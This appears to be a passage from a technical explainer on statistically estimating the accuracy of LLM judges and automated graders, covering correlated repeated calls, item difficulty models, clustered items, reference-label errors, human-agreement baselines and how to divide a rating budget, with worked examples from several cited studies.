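The standard latent class model for such data treats the ten calls as independent given the true label, so the number of approvals follows one binomial distribution for good items and another for bad ones. Suppose the invented reviewer always repeated its first verdict. On task A, 78% of the items would get ten approvals and 22% would get none. The model would fit these counts perfectly with a prevalence of 0.78 and a judge error rate of zero, even though the reviewer rejects 6% of good items and approves 30% of bad ones.

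The paper's alternative gives each item its own probability of approval, drawn from a Beta distribution around the judge's average for that class. The number of approvals within each class is then beta-binomial, as in the model for shrinkage over tasks. One extra parameter describes the correlation between calls. The human labels served only to check the results. Total error in the table is the false approval rate plus the false rejection rate.

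| | Binomial | Beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|
| Settings where the model underestimated total error | 42 of 42 | 26 of 42 |
| Settings where the 95% interval contained the false approval rate | 0 of 42 | 31 of 42 |
| Average width of that interval, balanced items | 0.043 | 0.526 |
| Average width of that interval, harder items | 0.057 | 0.382 |

The binomial model's median underestimate of total error was 0.31. The beta-binomial intervals reflect the uncertainty far better, but a developer can learn little about the judge from an interval that covers half the scale. The beta-binomial model also retains some bias when correlation is strong. In simulations with ten calls and a true total error of 0.25, it underestimated total error by 0.10 at a correlation of 0.75 and by 0.19 at 0.90.

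Human labels helped more than extra calls could. In the 35 settings where the judge was better than chance, labelling 10% of the items cut the average error in the estimated prevalence from 0.12 to 0.03. The drop somewhat overstates the benefit, because the researchers chose the labelled items to match the true mix of labels. The labels did not improve the classification of the remaining items.

Repeated calls add little precision, even if every item has a label. Suppose the reviewer judges 200 labelled items ten times each, and whether its verdict matches the label has a correlation of 0.7 between calls on the same item. The standard error of its accuracy falls from 0.023 with one call per item to 0.020 with ten. Treating the 2,000 verdicts as independent would wrongly give 0.007.

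### Easy and hard items

Judges that share no training data, prompts or design can still make correlated errors, because some items are harder than others. Suppose that 80% of items are easy and 20% are hard, that each judge is right on 99% of the easy items and 44% of the hard ones, and that errors are independent within each group. Each judge is then right on 88% of all items. Two judges are both wrong on 6.3% of all items, compared with the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent overall. The correlation between their errors is 0.46.

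The majority of three such judges is right 88.2% of the time, compared with 96.0% for three independent judges of the same accuracy. The extra judges make the verdict slightly more accurate on easy items but less accurate on hard ones, where most judges are usually wrong.

A single accuracy of 0.88 also doesn't describe either group, and it changes with the share of hard items. If 40% of new items are hard, accuracy drops to 0.77, although the judge has not changed. Sensitivity and specificity shift in the same way.

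Difficulty models give each item its own parameter. GLAD, which Whitehill and colleagues proposed in 2009, sets the log-odds of a correct label to the annotator's ability times the item's easiness, so every annotator's accuracy is close to one half on the hardest items. Item response theory, developed for educational tests, usually subtracts difficulty from ability, so even good annotators can be wrong more often than right on hard items.

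Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, combine item response theory with Dawid and Skene's model. The probability that annotator j labels item i correctly is

λᵢ + (1 − λᵢ) × logistic(δᵢ(αⱼ − βᵢ))

where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and α is the annotator's sensitivity or specificity on the log-odds scale, depending on the true label. The item has a difficulty β, a discrimination δ, which measures how sharply it separates strong annotators from weak ones, and a probability λ of guessing correctly. With λ = 0 and δ = 1, the reviewer's sensitivity of 0.94 applies to an item of difficulty 0. It falls to 0.68 at difficulty 2 and 0.22 at difficulty 4.

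One study compared 18 versions of the model on about 4,000 dental X-rays, which five dentists checked for signs of decay. It simulated new datasets from each fitted version and compared the number of positive votes per X-ray with the real data. Dawid–Skene failed this check (p < 0.001) because its simulated data had too many split votes and too little agreement. Adding only a difficulty parameter for each X-ray was enough for the model to pass (p = 0.22).

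However, adding item difficulty to Dawid–Skene slightly worsened its predictions of held-out ratings in a dataset where nearly 200 crowd workers judged whether one sentence follows from another. On the X-rays, some models that failed the check predicted held-out ratings better than the models that passed.

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses an item response model to separate an LLM judge's properties from the quality of the samples it scores. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) finds that some summaries are easy for people to rate but hard for LLM judges, and that these can be partly predicted from features of the summary, the source text and the system that wrote the summary. How difficult human reviewers think an item is is therefore an unreliable guide to whether a judge will fail on it.

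Difficulty parameters are of little use when one judge gives one verdict per item, because a single mismatch could come from a hard item or from a slip on an easy one. A developer can still compare groups of items, such as short and long responses.

### Finding the verdicts to check

A panel provides more information about individual items. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* scores the risk that a panel's verdict on a given item is wrong, without using labels. Its model predicts each judge's stated probability for a verdict from the other judges' answers. The risk score combines three signals:

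- how close the panel's average predicted probability is to one half
- how uncertain the judges are and how far their stated probabilities depart from the predictions
- how much the probabilities change when the order of the answers or the marking instructions change

The last signal can reveal mistakes that a vote count would miss. On one Chatbot Arena item, every judge chose the wrong response, but the verdict was so sensitive to these changes that the item got a risk score of 0.967 out of 1.

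Across five benchmarks, a wrong verdict got a higher risk score than a right one 70.2% of the time on average. The figure was 67.3% for the best simpler method (the entropy of the panel's average probability) and 65% for the uncertainty from a Dawid–Skene model. Majority votes were wrong on about 27% of all items and on 14.7% of the half with the lowest risk scores, compared with 17.4% of the lowest-risk half under the simpler method. The improvement helps decide which items people should review first, but about one in seven verdicts in the low-risk half was still wrong. Reference labels for a random sample of the low-risk items would show their error rate in a particular application.

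### Items from the same source

The items in a calibration set can also depend on each other. If 200 items come from 20 documents, a judge that misunderstands one document may be wrong on several of its items. Unlike correlation between judges, this makes a single judge's standard error too small, even if every label is known. With m items per document and a correlation of ρ between matches within a document, the effective number of items is

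n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

This is the formula for effective votes applied to documents. With ten items per document and ρ = 0.2, the 200 items carry as much information as 200/2.8, or about 71, independent ones. If task A's items were grouped and correlated this way, the standard error of its agreement rate would rise from 0.023 to 0.038, and the 95% interval would widen from 0.83–0.92 to 0.78–0.94. In the shrinkage formula with κ = 20, the weight on the task's own rate would fall from 0.91 to 0.78.

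| Labelled items | Documents | Effective items | Standard error at 0.88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 200 | 0.023 |
| 200 | 100 | 167 | 0.025 |
| 200 | 20 | 71 | 0.038 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 93 | 0.034 |

Labelling 800 more items from the same 20 documents would help less than spreading the original 200 over 100 documents.

A developer can compute a suitable interval without knowing ρ. If the documents have equal numbers of items, the standard error is the standard deviation of the 20 document-level agreement rates divided by √20. The multiplier for a 95% interval is then 2.09 instead of 1.96, because there are only 20 rates. If the documents differ in size, the developer can resample whole documents with replacement many times and see how much the agreement rate varies.

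The same precaution applies to votes from a panel. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* analyses 1,000 votes by ten judges on 100 pairs of responses, both as 1,000 independent observations and as 100 observations, one per pair. Treating the votes as independent makes the evidence look stronger than it is and can change the conclusion of a significance test.

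## When the reference itself makes mistakes

Most of the calculations so far treat the reference label as the truth. Whether that is reasonable depends on what the developer wants the judge to do.

### The reference as definition or as evidence

One view is that the reference decision is the target by definition. A software project might want an automated reviewer that predicts whether its maintainers, who control what enters the code, would accept a change. If they would reject it, "reject" is the right prediction, even if an outsider thinks their reasons are poor. Users' votes on chatbot answers are similar, because there is no further fact about which answer a user prefers. On this view, only the judge's agreement with the reference needs measuring, and there are no reference errors to correct for.

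The other position treats the reference as a noisy measurement of something that exists independently of it, such as whether a program has a security hole. The reference agent is then one more annotator with its own confusion matrix, and agreement matters only as evidence about the judge's accuracy. A noisy reference need not be human. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* warns that the tests used to grade AI-written code can be too strict, because they were written to check one specific change and not every valid solution.

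One way to tell which position applies is to ask whether the developer would withdraw a label on learning that the reference agent had overlooked something. Many labels reflect both errors and differences in judgment. For example, a nurse rating the urgency of a case can misread the chart or can be more cautious than a colleague.

Even on the first position, the developer has to decide whose decision counts. If the same maintainer might decide differently next week, the target is a probability of approval, and no judge can match every decision. *TreeAgent* (2026) describes a system for labelling bias in forestry data. Only one expert labelled each tree, so the paper presents its score as agreement with that expert rather than as a measure of correctness.

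### Correcting agreement for reference errors

Suppose that there are two possible labels, and that the judge has accuracy a and the reference accuracy r, whatever the true label. If their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = ar + (1 − a)(1 − r)

Solving for the judge's accuracy gives

a = (agreement + r − 1)/(2r − 1)

On task A the agreement rate is 0.88. If the reference is right 95% of the time, the judge's accuracy a is 0.83/0.90, or 0.92. This is higher than the agreement rate because some of the disagreements are caused by mistakes in the reference.

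The correction matters most for the rarer class. If the reference is wrong on 5% of the items in each class, about 8 of its 50 rejections on task A are good items. Correcting for the reference's errors raises the reviewer's specificity from 0.70 to 0.82, but its sensitivity only from 0.94 to 0.95.

These results depend heavily on independence. Let x be the share of items on which both are wrong. The reference is wrong on 5% of items, so the judge is right and the reference wrong on 0.05 − x. The two disagree on 12% of items, so the judge is wrong and the reference right on 0.12 − (0.05 − x), or 0.07 + x. The judge's total error rate is therefore 0.07 + 2x. Since x can be anything from 0 to 0.05, a can lie anywhere from 0.83 to 0.93. For an agreement rate of at least one half and a reference that is right more often than wrong, the general bounds are

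agreement + r − 1 ≤ a ≤ 1 − |agreement − r|

| Reference accuracy | Judge's accuracy if errors are independent | Possible range otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.83–0.93 |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.78–0.98 |
| 0.85 | impossible | 0.73–0.97 |

In the last row the formula gives 1.04. If a judge's errors are independent of the reference's, the judge cannot agree with the reference more often than the reference is right. When a judge's agreement is higher than that by more than sampling error could explain, the judge and the reference make some of the same errors.

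The ranges in the last column do not come from sampling error, so labelling more items would not narrow them.

### When shared errors flatter the judge

The agreement rate counts an item as a success when the judge and the reference are both wrong, and as a failure when only the reference is wrong. It therefore overstates the judge's accuracy if the judge repeats more than half of the reference's mistakes. A reference with an accuracy of 0.95 makes 10 mistakes on the 200 items of task A. If the judge repeats none of them, its accuracy is 0.93. If it repeats five, its accuracy is 0.88, the same as the agreement rate. If it repeats all ten, its accuracy is 0.83.

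If the reference labels come from a model related to the judge, the two may make the same errors, since models from one family tend to fail on the same items. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, the judge's accuracy would be 0.87, but the formula that assumes independent errors would still give 0.92.

The distortion can be larger when reviewers see the judge's verdict before they decide. Suppose a judge has an accuracy of 0.80, a reviewer working alone has an accuracy of 0.95, and their errors are independent. They agree on 77% of items. If the reviewer instead sees the judge's verdict first and accepts it unchecked on 40% of items, agreement rises to 86% and the reviewer's accuracy falls to 0.89. Putting these two figures into the correction formula gives an estimate of 0.96 for the judge's accuracy, which is still 0.80.

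Some people do accept a machine's suggestions this readily. According to Slator's *Google Translation Evaluation 2025*, researchers gave raters translations in which an automatic system had marked errors, and planted a few false marks. Most raters deleted the false marks, but a minority kept around 80% of them. The researchers also found that starting from good automatic annotations improved the ratings overall. Showing raters suggestions may therefore help them produce good labels, but those labels are a poor test of the system that made the suggestions.

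### Estimating the reference's accuracy

The table of judge decisions against reference decisions is not enough to estimate r, because two annotators' agreement does not determine both of their accuracies. Adding a third annotator with independent errors would make r estimable, as in the 1979 model. The other options are repeated reference decisions and adjudication.

If two equally accurate reviewers decide the same items with independent errors, they agree at a rate of r² + (1 − r)², so

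r = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1))/2

An agreement rate of 0.905 between the reviewers gives r = 0.95, with a standard error of about 0.01 on 200 items. Developers can also ask one reviewer to decide everything twice, but this only catches inconsistent mistakes. For example, a reviewer who approves everything agrees perfectly with their earlier decisions. Errors that two reviewers share also raise the estimate, so it is safer to treat the result as an upper limit on r.

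In adjudication, a more careful reviewer settles the disagreements between the judge and the reference. Task A has 24 of them. If the adjudicator sides with the judge on 9, the judge appears to be right on 176 + 9 = 185 of the 200 items, or 0.925. This assumes that all 176 agreed labels are correct, but the judge and the reference can both be wrong on the same item, as in the FDA's example, and adjudicating only disagreements misses those errors. The adjudicator should therefore also check a random sample of agreed items. If 60 of them contain no mistakes, the error rate among agreed items is probably below 5%, which would put the judge's accuracy on these 200 items between 0.88 and 0.925.

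### Human agreement as a yardstick

Many evaluations avoid estimating r and instead compare how often the judge agrees with people with how often people agree with each other. If the people are equally accurate and all errors are independent, this is a sound test of whether the judge is more accurate than they are. A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. For example, if errors are independent, two people who are each right 80% of the time agree on 68% of yes/no items, while a perfect judge would agree with each of them on 80%.

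*From Days to Minutes* (Kim, Kung and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent that decides how urgently a patient's home readings, such as blood pressure, need attention. Six clinicians graded 500 readings on a four-level scale, with three clinicians per reading. Two clinicians grading the same reading agreed 59.7% of the time, and the agent agreed with individual clinicians 62.1% of the time. When each clinician regraded 20 readings, they repeated their own grade 75.8% of the time on average, with individual rates from 55% to 95%.

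Under a one-coin model with four classes, these agreement rates would correspond to an accuracy of about 0.76 for the clinicians and 0.80 for the agent. The model fits this task poorly, because the levels are ordered and borderline readings are hard for everybody. Still, it shows that raters who agree about 60% of the time can be right more often than that.

Kim and colleagues also compared the agent with each clinician. The reference was the decision of the other two reviewers of the same reading, where those two agreed. The agent caught 39 of 40 emergencies and the clinicians caught 24 of 40. Part of the difference comes from the agent's lower threshold for calling a reading an emergency. In the comparison with the majority vote, the agent called 56 of 467 readings emergencies, while the clinicians' majority called 24. However, the agent's overall rate of grading too high was within the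 clinicians' range, so a lower threshold may not explain the whole difference.

Two physicians then adjudicated the 17 readings that the agent had graded at least two levels above the majority. Working separately, one gave a higher grade than the original majority in 15 cases and the other in 16. After discussion, they did so in all 17. The original clinicians may well have missed something in these cases, but the adjudicators had read the agent's full reasoning, so their decisions were not independent of it. They also didn't examine any of the 38 readings that the agent had graded too low, or any on which the agent and the majority agreed. Their decisions therefore can't be used to estimate the accuracy of either the agent or the majority.

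The result was the reverse for an automated grader from Google DeepMind. Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026), in *MKA*, had an LLM agent check professional documents against detailed lists of criteria and pass or fail each one. Three experts independently graded one document for each of 50 tasks. The experts agreed with each other on 99.8% of judgements, and the agent agreed with them on 96.2% (95% interval 94.7% to 97.6%). The agent passed 7.1% of the criteria that most experts failed, and failed 2.1% of those that most experts passed.

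The experts are so consistent that correcting for their independent slips would hardly change the autorater's estimated accuracy. Singh and colleagues describe the autorater as reaching 96.4% of the human ceiling, but it disagreed with an expert about 19 times as often as another expert did. The experts are consistent because the criteria state the expected values and tolerances, so everyone checks against the same answers. If a criterion contained a wrong value, the experts and the autorater could all apply it faithfully, and the agreement rates would not reveal the mistake.

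The clinical agent meets the standard of human agreement with 62% agreement, while the autorater falls short with 96%. This standard can be easier to meet on work where people often disagree, so a report that a judge "matches human agreement" means little unless it gives both the judge's agreement rate and the rate at which people agree with each other.

### Reviewing merged code again

In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the research organisation METR measured how often maintainers confirm decisions that their projects have already made. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which AI agents fix real problems in open-source software and automated tests grade the fixes. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes and 47 human-written ones that the projects had merged. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written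 each change.

The maintainers accepted 68% of the merged changes, or about 32 of 47. A judge that predicted the original decisions perfectly would have disagreed with the new reviews on nearly a third of these items. Carelessness could be one reason, but the maintainers also worked without the usual automated checks, and many of the issues were old. Most rejections also seem to have been close calls, since the maintainers rated about 85% of the merged changes as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable.

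The 68% is not an estimate of r, because the projects had accepted all 47 changes. It does not measure how often maintainers would accept a change they should reject.

METR divides every maintainer acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a raw rate of 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%. If the adjusted score is read as the share of changes that deserve merging, this division is the Rogan–Gladen correction with a maintainer sensitivity of 0.68 and specificity of 1. With a specificity of 0.90, the same 34% would give 41%. The 0.68 baseline is also imprecise. Its Wilson interval runs from 0.54 to 0.80, which would put the adjusted score between 43% and 63%. METR's own intervals leave out this uncertainty.

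The main result was that the automated tests passed, on average, 35 percentage points more of the AI-written changes than the maintainers accepted. The adjustment reduces this gap to 24 points, so noise in the reference could explain part of the tests' apparent leniency, but probably not most of it.

### Scoring systems with several fallible reviewers

When several reviewers have labelled each item, a developer can model their errors instead of treating the majority vote as the truth. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) does this to score AI systems from human ratings. It assumes that each response has a hidden level of correctness, such as incorrect, partly correct or correct. Its parameters are the prevalence of each level and a confusion matrix for each reviewer. The matrix can represent, for example, a strict reviewer who often marks correct work as partly correct. EM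 estimates these parameters, using priors that keep the probabilities away from 0 and 1.

STABLEVAL uses the output to give each response its expected credit, whereas the usual method assigns each response its most probable level. If the three levels are worth 0, 0.5 and 1, and a response has probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, its credit is 0.15 + 0.60 = 0.75, while the most probable level would give it 1. A system's score is the average credit of its responses.

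Bonagiri and colleagues mainly want rankings that stay the same when some reviewers drop out. On human judgements of six chatbots, where two reviewers agreed only 53% of the time, expected credit gave more stable rankings than majority vote or hard Dawid–Skene labels. On two datasets that each compared only two systems, every method gave perfectly stable rankings. On the fourth dataset, a small set of medical summaries, expected credit gave slightly less stable rankings than the other two methods.

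Stability is useful but doesn't establish accuracy, since a method that ranked systems alphabetically would be perfectly stable. In the simulations, where the truth was known, hard Dawid–Skene labels had a lower mean squared error than expected credit. This is surprising because expected credit should have the lowest error on average if its probabilities are right. The priors or the fitting may have distorted the probabilities. A bias that most reviewers share would also appear in the scores.

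The same approach would work for checking a judge against a panel, with the panel's probabilities replacing the majority label. It would be sensible to compute those probabilities without the judge's vote, so that the judge does not help set the standard it is measured against.

### How many raters an item needs

Estimating probabilities from a panel requires several ratings per item, which leaves less money for labelling new items. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) point out in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* that evaluators often assume, without saying so, that human responses are reliable enough to serve as a single gold standard. Some of the same researchers, from Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology, then studied how to divide a fixed budget between rating more items and using more raters per item.

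In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated two models, one that answers like the human raters and one with random noise added to its answers. They looked for the smallest total number of ratings that let a significance test distinguish the two. The table gives that total and the number of raters per item that worked best with it. "Majority answer" means checking whether a model's most common answer matches the raters'. "Full distribution" means comparing the shares of all answers.

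| Source of the rating patterns | Majority answer: total ratings | Raters per item | Full distribution: total ratings | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive text | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job tweets, first question | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, third question | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

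In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Google's summary of the work, Korn and Welty (2026) write that the usual one to five raters are often too few and that reliable results often need more than ten. That advice applies to measuring the range of opinion. For matching the majority, they too recommend adding items rather than raters, and one or two raters per item were best in four of the five rows.

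The largest panels in the table are impractical, because a thousand ratings with 120 raters per item cover only about eight items, which could hardly represent a judge's real work. The simulation also measures something narrower than a judge's accuracy. Each simulated model answers an item as many times as there are raters, so with larger panels even the noisy model's most common answer is usually right, and the two models become harder to distinguish. Pandita and colleagues did not test their recommendations on newly collected data.

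Estimating one judge's accuracy involves a similar trade-off. Suppose that a developer can afford 600 reference decisions, each with accuracy r = 0.90 and independent errors, and that the judge's accuracy is 0.92. If r is known exactly, labelling 600 items once gives a standard error of 0.019 for the judge's accuracy, compared with 0.023 for labelling 200 items three times and taking the majority. If the estimate of r has a standard error of 0.02, these figures become 0.028 and 0.025, so labelling 200 items three times is more precise. Estimating r that precisely would take about 145 items with two independent decisions each. It therefore makes sense to collect one decision on most items and two on a random subset.

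The same few people usually label many items, which makes the data less informative than the number of ratings suggests. A follow-up paper, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026), resampled real ratings while keeping track of who gave them. In the toxicity data, the same raters had labelled comments in batches of 20. With this accounted for, distinguishing the two models by accuracy took 2,500 ratings instead of 500. If one person supplies every reference label, labelling more items measures agreement with that person more precisely but does not average out their strictness or blind spots.
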